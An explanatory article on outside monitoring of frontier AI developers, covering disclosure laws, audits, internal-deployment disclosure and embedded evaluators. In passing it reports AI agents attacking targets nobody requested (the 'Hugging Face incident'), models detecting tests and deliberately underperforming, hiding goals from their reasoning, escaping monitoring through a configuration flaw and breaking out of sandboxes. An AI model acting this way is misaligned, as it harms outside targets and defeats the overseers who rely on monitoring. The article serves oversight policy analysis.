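# Monitoring and surveillance of AI development as a way to reduce risk

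## What it means to monitor AI development

Monitoring of AI development is the regular gathering of information about AI projects by someone other than the team doing the work. Government offices, independent testing organisations, rival states or the public may monitor frontier developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable general AI models of their time. Some researchers, officials and company heads hold that a moderate amount of monitoring makes dangerous outcomes less likely, because outsiders can catch hazards that a developer missed or did not disclose, and because developers behave better when they expect to be checked. These outcomes include models helping people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and models escaping their developers' control.

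In September 2026, Amodei (2026), the head of the frontier developer Anthropic, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to his company. He called this the key step for verification, which means checking that a party keeps to a rule or agreement without having to take its word. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House Accord on AI safety practices, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*) that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Readers have disagreed about how much outside monitoring the accord provides. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves",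 while Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, took it as support for steps like his own.

Monitoring has drawn several objections. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted critics would say that strict rules would lock in his company's dominance. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that people have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long interest in AI risk. Some supporters of a ban on frontier development see monitoring as a stopgap at best. The web essay *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* argues that monitoring should not last forever, and guesses that permanently holding humanity at its present level of competence would take "draconian control of people's thoughts and activities".

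### How a frontier model comes about, and where an outsider could look

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, describes the stages of developing a frontier model. Developers first gather and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips then run for weeks or months, adjusting the model after its mistakes until it has learned the patterns in the data. In post-training, developers reward good outputs, penalise bad ones and train the model further on particular subjects. A training run is any process that uses computation on data to produce or improve a model. Compute is the chips and processing used in a training run, and is often counted in arithmetic operations. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone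 who has the weights can run the model. Developers also guard algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for getting more capability from the same compute.

A leading AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that these costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Scientists ordinarily check a result by repeating the experiment, but few people outside the industry can afford to do that here, so they have to examine what the developer did.

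Monitoring could start before the training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers notify their government before each frontier run, report large data centres, describe their security and share the results of safety tests. Only a few companies can carry out such runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden would be limited. During development, an outsider could ask a company for its compute accounts. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking how a company divides its compute among training, experiments, internal use of its models and customers. If the share for internal use grows relative to the customers' share, AI may be taking over more of the research. Companies probably already keep these accounts for budgeting, but agreeing on categories is hard.

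Outsiders have the least visibility into internal use, a developer's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its research and operations. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site with real-time access to a plant's monitoring data. AI rules mostly start to apply when a company releases a model to others. By then the model may have spent months writing the company's code and launching its own training runs. In a 2026 case known as the Hugging Face incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. According to *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, tests of the final model could not have caught the incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo was preparing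 to become an embedded evaluator at the time and so had an interest in this conclusion, but its point about timing still holds.

### Monitoring developers, monitoring models, watching the public

Developers also monitor their own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. *Read the Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists tools for this that include checking a model's actions, reading its written reasoning, testing its behaviour and probing its internal activity. This differs from monitoring AI development, in which outsiders watch the company rather than the company watching its software. The two are easy to confuse because they overlap in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, puts a developer's monitoring of its agents among the first things that outside evaluators should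 examine.

States can also use AI to surveil their citizens, which is a separate subject from monitoring AI development. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei on the danger of powerful AI in the hands of China's "high-tech surveillance state", and then on AI companies as the next tier of risk, because they control the data centres, the models and the expertise, and in some cases reach many millions of users daily. A person can consistently want less surveillance of citizens and more monitoring of companies.

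### The forms that monitoring can take

Four questions separate the forms: who watches, what they see, who learns of it, and what can follow.

| Form | Who watches | What they see | Who learns of it | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports | Anyone who cares to read | What the developer chooses, or the law obliges it, to publish | Everyone | Criticism, lost custom, pressure for new law |
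| Confidential reports | A government office | Planned training runs, security, test results | Officials | Questions, and orders where the law allows them |
| Outside tests | Third-party evaluators (organisations outside the developer) or a state institute | How a model behaves, usually shortly before release | The developer, sometimes the public | Extra safeguards or a delay |
| Embedded assessments | Outside evaluators with employee-like access | Internal systems, staff and documents | The developer, and the public through reports | A warning to the company's leadership, or publication |
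| Data-centre checks | Inspectors, possibly from another state | Chips and the work they do | The parties to an agreement | A finding of breach, then sanctions |
| Espionage | An intelligence service | Whatever spies, hackers and informants can reach | Its own government | Secret counter-measures or diplomacy |
| Full openness | Everyone, rivals included | Methods, results, perhaps model weights | Everyone | Correction by others, and copying |

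Some forms of monitoring count as surveillance because they are continuous or intrusive, or because they do not depend on the consent of those watched. Espionage clearly counts, and so does a permanent team of evaluators inside a company, even if the company invited them, because their monitoring is continuous.

Monitoring methods can be combined. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds in-house auditors modeled on compliance monitors in finance, protected channels for whistleblowers, and AI systems that look for forbidden activity while keeping everything else private. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists hacking, spies, leaks and interviews as ways to detect covert projects, meaning those hidden from whoever is entitled to monitor them.

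Public reports depend most on the developer's good faith. Anthropic's run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Outside tests remove some of that choice. In May 2026 the American government signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But independent tests can still leave the public uninformed. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by August the White House had a framework for vetting frontier models before release, but planned to share the details only with a select group of companies. No one outside the government and those companies would be able to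 judge whether the framework is sound.

Banking offers the fullest model of how monitoring can lead to action. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as the combined power to gather information and to act on it at the supervisor's discretion. Bank supervisors read internal documents, interview employees at every level and can demand changes. An AI supervisor could begin with informal advice, go on to require changes or delay a launch, and in extreme cases revoke a licence. Wills concedes that such officials may grow too deferential to the industry, exceed their remit, use their discretion arbitrarily or become a target for hackers. Without any such authority, though, the developer decides whether anything is done about a finding.

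### From seeing to acting

For monitoring to prevent harm by detecting danger, the danger must leave traces that an outsider can see. Someone must notice the traces and understand what they mean, and someone with the power to intervene must do so before the harm is done. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to doubt each of these four steps.

Outsiders have a limited view of AI development because developers disclose only part of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that came up and their models' results on internal tests. Problems are hard to notice because models can increasingly tell tests apart from real use, and some have deliberately underperformed in experiments. Researchers often cannot trace why a given input led to a given output, so a strange result may be a harmless quirk or the first sign of something worse. Responses lag because models improve from month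 to month while major laws usually take years, and a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

The chance that monitoring stops a danger is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, so it can be low even when no single step looks hopeless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's internal agent has begun copying files to places where they don't belong, leaving traces in logs that outside evaluators are allowed to read. The evaluators have a 0.6 chance of noticing the traces and, if they do, a 0.7 chance of understanding that the problem is more than a bug. If they report it, there is a 0.5 chance that someone acts in time. The chance that all three steps succeed is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.21, so monitoring fails about four times in five. If the evaluators can see the relevant logs in only half of such cases, the chance of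 success falls to about one in ten.

By the same arithmetic, noticing every problem would raise the overall probability from 0.21 to 0.35, understanding every problem noticed would raise it to 0.30, and always acting on what was understood would raise it to 0.42. In this example, the power to halt a project would therefore help more than sharper tests, though the ranking could change with different numbers. Adding a second team of evaluators with the same odds would raise the probability to about 0.38, but only if the two teams failed independently. Teams that read the same logs and report to the same reluctant managers will tend to fail together. The benefit of monitoring is also smaller than the full 0.21, since the developer's own staff would have dealt with some of these cases anyway.

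Monitoring can also work through deterrence, before anyone finds anything. A developer tempted to skip a safety test can weigh the saving against the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. If that chance is again the invented 0.21, a penalty worth 60 outweighs a saving worth 10, because 0.21 × 60 = 12.6, but a penalty worth 40 does not, because 0.21 × 40 = 8.4. Monitoring that often fails to lead to a penalty can therefore still deter, provided the penalty is heavy and the developer believes the threat. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* relies on this effect when it predicts that regulation, together with the difficulty of getting enough compute, would discourage unsafe or secret runs. Deterrence is less useful against flaws the developer does not know about, because the threat of exposure can at most make the developer search harder for them.

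### An early proposal

Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic made the case for monitoring in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), before chatbots reached the general public. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as doing so continually to detect changes.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure the capabilities and effects of AI systems already in use, such as whether a face-recognition product works equally well for people of different skin types. To anticipate what was coming, governments would also track which research fields were advancing, how much compute and data the leading results required, and which organisations controlled the talent, chips and data. Governments already used inflation figures to run economic policy and traffic counts to plan roads, but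 for AI they consulted experts only now and then, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too ad hoc and too slow.

They argue that companies know far more about their systems than governments do, and that the gap widens as the technology advances. Eventually, they say, a company deploys something that surprises policymakers, who must respond under pressure with little idea of what the technology can do. The result is "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". Meanwhile, industry fills the information gap with measurements that suit its own commercial interests. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench rules that do not work, while governments that wait for proof may leave people exposed. Better monitoring would shorten the wait, but governments would still have to decide how much evidence is enough.

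Whittlestone and Clark also hoped that if governments published rankings of AI systems, companies would hesitate to deploy harmful ones. Their example was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit that found commercial vision systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, after which IBM updated its product. This is good evidence that exposing a fault can lead a company to fix it, but weaker evidence for deterrence, since IBM acted only after the audit had found the fault. They also warned that their scheme could fail if a government funded a measurement body without connecting it well to the officials who make decisions, and they advised starting with small pilot projects that met a specific policy need.

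The proposal was modest by later standards. It sought only information that an ordinary customer could obtain, and it expressly disclaimed privileged access to companies' intellectual property. This limit was more acceptable when researchers published so many of their methods and results. Two years later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), which adapted the proposal for Britain, noted that OpenAI had released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, hardware, training compute or data composition. OpenAI had cited competition and safety as its reasons. The institute recommended that the British government ask frontier developers to notify it when they began a large training run, which customers could not have known.

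## The case for disclosure laws and outside audits

Most laws that require frontier developers to disclose safety information follow an approach its supporters call "trust but verify". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, first outlined it. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the resulting law. Developers hold much of the relevant expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards but requires them to disclose the supporting evidence, which public bodies then check.

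Supporters present disclosure laws as a way to avoid the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting too early and acting too late. A detailed safety rule may be out of date within a year, but a duty to disclose stays useful longer because it makes the company report whatever it currently tests for and what it does about the results. Those reports also give legislators evidence to use when they write firmer rules. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise recommends that lawmakers begin by mandating transparency, on the grounds that detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI.

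Singer and colleagues present disclosure as a first step. They say California still has to build its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since moved to interested parties. One writer now works for Anthropic, another works for the California office that receives the companies' reports, and an adviser now works for OpenAI.

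### From a federal reporting duty to SB 53

The federal government first tried mandatory reporting through President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023. It required companies to notify the Commerce Department of current or planned training runs that used more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report who held the model weights, how those weights were protected, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the rule was final.

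California's first attempt went further than the order. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required outside audits, a shutdown mechanism and liability for catastrophic harm. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it would restrict all uses of frontier AI alike and was poorly suited to the pace of change. He then convened the group whose report became the basis of a milder bill, SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described the bill's approach as "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

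### What SB 53 requires

California's law, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including both the original run and later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained or started training such a model is a frontier developer. Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers and have heavier duties. Unlike the 2023 order, the law doesn't require anyone to announce a training run.

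Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

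Large developers must publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds the company treats as dangerous, what it does when a model crosses one, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The company must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

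A developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must issue a transparency report. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far third-party evaluators took part. The company may redact trade secrets and passages related to security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

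A model used only inside the company does not require such a report, but large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow "another reasonable schedule."

Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An event counts as a critical safety incident if it fits one of these descriptions:

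- someone gains access to, alters or steals the model weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

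Employees may also report dangers. The law forbids developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure.

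SB 53's whistleblower protections, however, cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. "Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a breach of SB 53. But SB 53 doesn't protect an engineer outside the safety staff who reports a danger that breaks no law.

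Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. A company just over the $500 million threshold earns that in about eighteen hours. If a violation had a 0.21 chance of leading to the full penalty (the invented figure used earlier for the chance that monitoring succeeds), the expected fine would be $210,000. Delaying a major release could easily cost more, so the law has to deter violations largely through the embarrassment of a public case.

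### What New York, Illinois and the European Union add

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature had also passed an audit requirement. According to NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026), negotiators removed it after months of talks that industry heavily influenced.

Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the law as very similar to those in California and New York except for this requirement, the first of its kind in any state. Each year an independent auditor must check whether a large developer has complied with its own published framework. The auditor can therefore catch a company that skipped a test it had promised to run, but would not fault a company for promising too little.

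The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model does so once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, even if training hasn't finished. They can show that they comply by signing the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), under which they agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risk. This goes further than the Illinois audit, which only checks whether a company has done what it promised.

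The code does, however, let a company skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. With so few qualified evaluators, the second exception could matter a good deal.

| Rule | When it applies | Outside check | Time to report an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | From January 2026 | None required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | $1 million per violation |
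| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | None required | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yearly audit against the company's own framework | 72 hours | $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | From August 2025, with Commission enforcement from August 2026 | Independent tests of the model, with exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

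The Illinois date, deadline and penalty are the least certain entries. They come from da Costa's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, a short news item written before the governor signed the bill.

OpenAI favors the similarity of the state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the company endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

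### Compliance in the first year

Much of the evidence about compliance with SB 53 is closed to the public. The law exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from California's public records act. State officials don't have to start publishing anonymised reports on incidents and whistleblowing until January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell how many incidents companies have reported, or whether each large developer has submitted its summaries.

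The published documents are easier to check, because anyone can compare them with what the company promised. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports such a comparison by the Midas Project, a private watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for the danger of losing control of a model. The group says OpenAI had not done so for its new Astra models. If that is right, OpenAI may have breached its duties to summarise its assessments and to follow its own framework. This is still an accusation, which the state would have to prove in court.

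The Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unprompted, exposed a gap in California's SB 53. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident, and that Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote it, considers this a mistake. Of the four kinds of incident the law defines, two require death or bodily injury, and another requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised. A model that escaped and did $900 million of damage without hurting anyone would probably fit none of the four. The closest match, deception of the developer, covers only deception that is aimed at the developer's own controls and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

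Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly committee that reviewed SB 53, is less definite than Pho. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), she says it is unclear whether any of the year's incidents met the reporting threshold, and that much of what the public knows about them came from companies' voluntary reports. Either way, the reporting duty did not guarantee a report in the kind of case its supporters had worried about. OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the company asked California in August 2026 to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed.

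### What companies could disclose about internal use

SB 53 requires companies to give the state summaries of the risk from internal use of their models, but it doesn't specify what the summaries should include about the models or the work the models do. The EU code is hardly more precise. It asks companies to describe how they have used a model and how they expect to use it. A company could satisfy either requirement with a few general paragraphs.

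Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill the gap. They are interested in models that do privileged work inside the company, such as writing training code, generating training data or testing other models, whether or not customers can also use them. They propose disclosures of four kinds:

- **Capabilities:** how the internal models relate to the public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computation for running models they take up.
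- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, whether they usually run for seconds, hours or days without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** what monitoring is in place, and whether the company has tried to get a model to fool it.
- **Governance:** which uses the company forbids, who has access, and what it plans to do if a model behaves worryingly.

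The share of changes that an expert reviews may be the most informative of these measures, and a regulator could not learn it from test scores. Suppose two companies both report that their models "assist with coding". If experts review 95% of the changes at one and 10% at the other, a sabotaged training process would be much more likely to go undetected at the second.

Some of this information is sensitive. Details about compute could reveal a company's research strategy, and competitors might speed up if they learned that it had moved a lot of compute to internal use. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose publishing only high-level summaries and sending the details to regulators or trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. They also propose that companies report test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They concede that some of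 the tests are hard to run reliably and may soon be too easy.

The argument that companies benefit from disclosure is less convincing when the disclosure makes them look bad. Identifying worrying uses can help a company fix them before they cause an accident. But the company faces the regulator's questions immediately, while the accident might never have happened anyway. A manager under pressure to ship could reasonably prefer to say less, which is a reason to make these disclosures compulsory.

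### Enforcing a standard that the company wrote

The main objection to framework laws is that each company writes the standard the state judges it by. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it approaches each of the ten topics, but sets no minimum for any of them. On a literal reading, a company could satisfy the third-party assessment requirement by explaining that it rarely uses third parties.

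Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks can encourage them to write vaguer ones. One developer might promise to delay any model that gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon, while another promises only to "consider appropriate mitigations". If both then release equally dangerous models without safeguards, the first can be fined for breaking its framework, but the second has probably complied with its own.

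Defenders reply that a published standard gives outsiders something to enforce. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation against OpenAI because OpenAI had made a specific commitment. Under SB 53, a company that weakens its framework has to publish the change and justify it within 30 days, and customers, journalists and its own staff can then object. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it harder for a company to commit to little in its framework and then exaggerate its safety in public. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

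The reply addresses broken promises but does little about promises that were weak from the start. Illinois's audit has the same limit, because the auditor measures the company against its own framework. Public criticism may keep the frameworks of well-known companies respectable for a while, but it is a poor substitute for a minimum standard when a competitor is about to release a better model.

Newsom's administration now accepts much of this objection. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline standards for all AI developers, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would also be able to order an emergency shutdown. Two newly signed laws prepare for these changes. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations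 that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

### Proposals that go further

Massachusetts may require outside judgement of the risk itself before California does. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment offered in July 2026, would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every 180 days, covering released models and any internal model that is materially more capable. The report would need enough evidence and reasoning for "a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion" about the level of risk, so the company would not set its own standard.

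The amendment also separates the jobs of auditor and evaluator. An auditor would check each year whether the company had followed its framework and met its other disclosure duties. An evaluator would examine the models at least every 120 days, with access to the most capable ones and to unredacted documents. The evaluator would independently assess each catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research, judge whether the company's redactions were appropriate, state any disagreement with the company's risk report, and publish its findings. The company could pay the evaluator at market rates, but payment could not depend on the result. Both duties would begin on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualified as a large developer, whichever was later.

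The Massachusetts Senate passed its AI provisions in the early hours of July 24 as part of a $575 million economic development package (Daily Hampshire Gazette, 2026, *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*). The House version has no AI provisions. The package was still in negotiation in early December and will fail if the two chambers do not agree by January 5, 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). OpenAI has warned that the proposal would cause confusion (Ryan, 2026, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*). The warning came only days before news that OpenAI had asked California for a stronger law. The two positions make some sense together if OpenAI mainly wants state laws to match.

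In California, Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1, on December 7, 2026. It would rewrite SB 53 to cover loss-of-control incidents like those of that summer, and cut the reporting deadline to 24 hours, or one hour when lives are at imminent risk. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally as well as before releasing it. The state would assign embedded evaluators to the largest companies, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. Mowshowitz (2026), whose commentary *RTFB* strongly endorses the bill, notes that it would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations and that the state's Attorney General is a co-sponsor. The bill has yet to go through the legislature.

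*The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), by the news site Transformer, compares three major proposals before Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

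Another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would set up a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody has formally introduced it. If Congress passed the draft unchanged, it might conflict with some of the testing and control rules that California is considering, and how much monitoring remained would depend on what the federal framework required.

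## The case for placing evaluators inside AI companies

Advocates of embedded assessments, in which evaluators work inside a company, think that disclosure laws and outside tests reveal too little about how the company uses its own models.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 with fairly generous access for an outside evaluator (METR, 2026). It used an API, an interface for sending queries to a model and receiving answers. METR could also query a version without the usual guardrails and read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI answered written questions. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

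METR could not have learned from those queries what OpenAI's own agents were doing that month, even with complete freedom to publish. The danger from an internal agent depends on which files and machines it can reach, which of its actions the company's monitoring software checks, and how soon a person reads the alerts. The company's summary figures can be misleading on all three points. OpenAI has reported that its monitoring misses less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but GovAI points out that the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face incident.

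Tests of a finished model can also miss problems that were visible during training. Signs that a model is covertly pursuing its own goal may grow during training and then disappear from its written reasoning before training ends. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model remarked that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. An evaluator needs access to intermediate versions of the model to follow such changes. This supports giving evaluators wider access, but not necessarily placing them inside the company, which could also provide those versions through an API.

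### Five benefits and three costs

The fullest argument for embedding evaluators is GovAI's September 2026 paper, whose lead author, Jacob Charnock, also led the proposal on disclosing internal use. The paper lists five benefits.

One argument for placing evaluators on site is security. Remote evaluators need login details that work over the internet, and anyone who stole them might be able to copy the model weights or remove safeguards. On site, the company can supply the laptops, lock the room and log what the evaluators do.

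Evaluators inside a company can also examine the live systems on which internal risks depend. In its first embedded assessment, METR found that changing a single setting at Anthropic let an agent's traffic escape monitoring, a flaw it called "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A company could build a replica for outsiders to test, but the outsiders would struggle to confirm that it matched the original, and it would soon be out of date.

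Embedding evaluators makes assessments deeper and more flexible, because they can question the engineers who run a system and follow up on surprising answers. It can also expose weaknesses before they cause an incident. If an incident does happen, the investigators already know the systems and have legal agreements in place.

These benefits overlap, and GovAI acknowledges that much of the value comes from deeper access. A company that hosted evaluators but gave them little access would gain some security and not much else. There is also little evidence that embedding evaluators prevents incidents. Only two embedded assessments had taken place before the paper. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026, and METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI that summer, investigating the Hugging Face incident. These assessments show that evaluators can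 find flaws this way, but not yet that companies hosting them have fewer incidents.

GovAI also lists three drawbacks. Evaluators may leave with trade secrets, uncover something that embarrasses the company, or uncover something that helps someone sue it. An American court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that invites evaluators may similarly be creating evidence against itself, while a rival that refuses them does not. GovAI replies that developers will largely have to accept this risk. That is reasonable, but it is also a reason to require every frontier developer to embed evaluators, so that the careful ones do not bear the risk alone.

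The remaining drawback is that embedding evaluators takes time and money. Few organisations can do this work, and staff they embed cannot spend that time testing models before release. In the OpenAI investigation, the AI-assisted analysis alone cost about $400,000 in API credits.

### Seven design questions

How much embedding achieves depends on its terms. GovAI sets out seven questions that a company and its evaluators need to settle.

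| Question | Options | GovAI's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems; staff; documents | All three, with the access that comparable employees have, and reasons for any refusal |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they meet agreed goals; continuously | Continuously |
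| When do they assess? | When the company chooses; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern the work? | Access rights; security rules; independence; legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
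| Where do serious concerns go? | No set route; a senior safety employee; the board or a similar body; a government body | To the senior employee, then the board, with government as a later backstop |

Evaluators would check whether monitoring software covers the activity that matters and recognises harmful behaviour, and whether its alerts reach a reviewer in time. They would test permissions by seeing whether agents can break out of sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, or obtain passwords and compute that their tasks don't require. To assess alignment, meaning whether models pursue the goals their developers intend, they would study intermediate versions and look for training tasks that reward cheating. They would also judge whether current methods are likely to work on models three, six and twelve months from now. This last task is the most ambitious and requires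 expertise close to that of a company's senior alignment researchers.

Evaluators need several kinds of information so they can check one against another. A policy document may state that staff review every alert, while the logs show a backlog and an engineer explains that a filter discards half of them. But employees may censor themselves in interviews or move sensitive conversations to channels the evaluators can't see.

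GovAI prefers a continuous presence because every other schedule has drawbacks. A company that chooses the date can invite evaluators when it expects a favourable review. A fixed calendar gives the company time to tidy up before each visit, and reviews triggered by events depend on the company to report those events. Unannounced visits avoid these problems, but they are hard to organise when each visitor needs vetting and a company laptop. Where evaluators are too scarce for a permanent team, GovAI would accept periodic reviews of flexible length, with follow-ups after major events, as a stopgap. The OpenAI investigation shows why the length should be flexible, since the team had planned two days on site and needed six.

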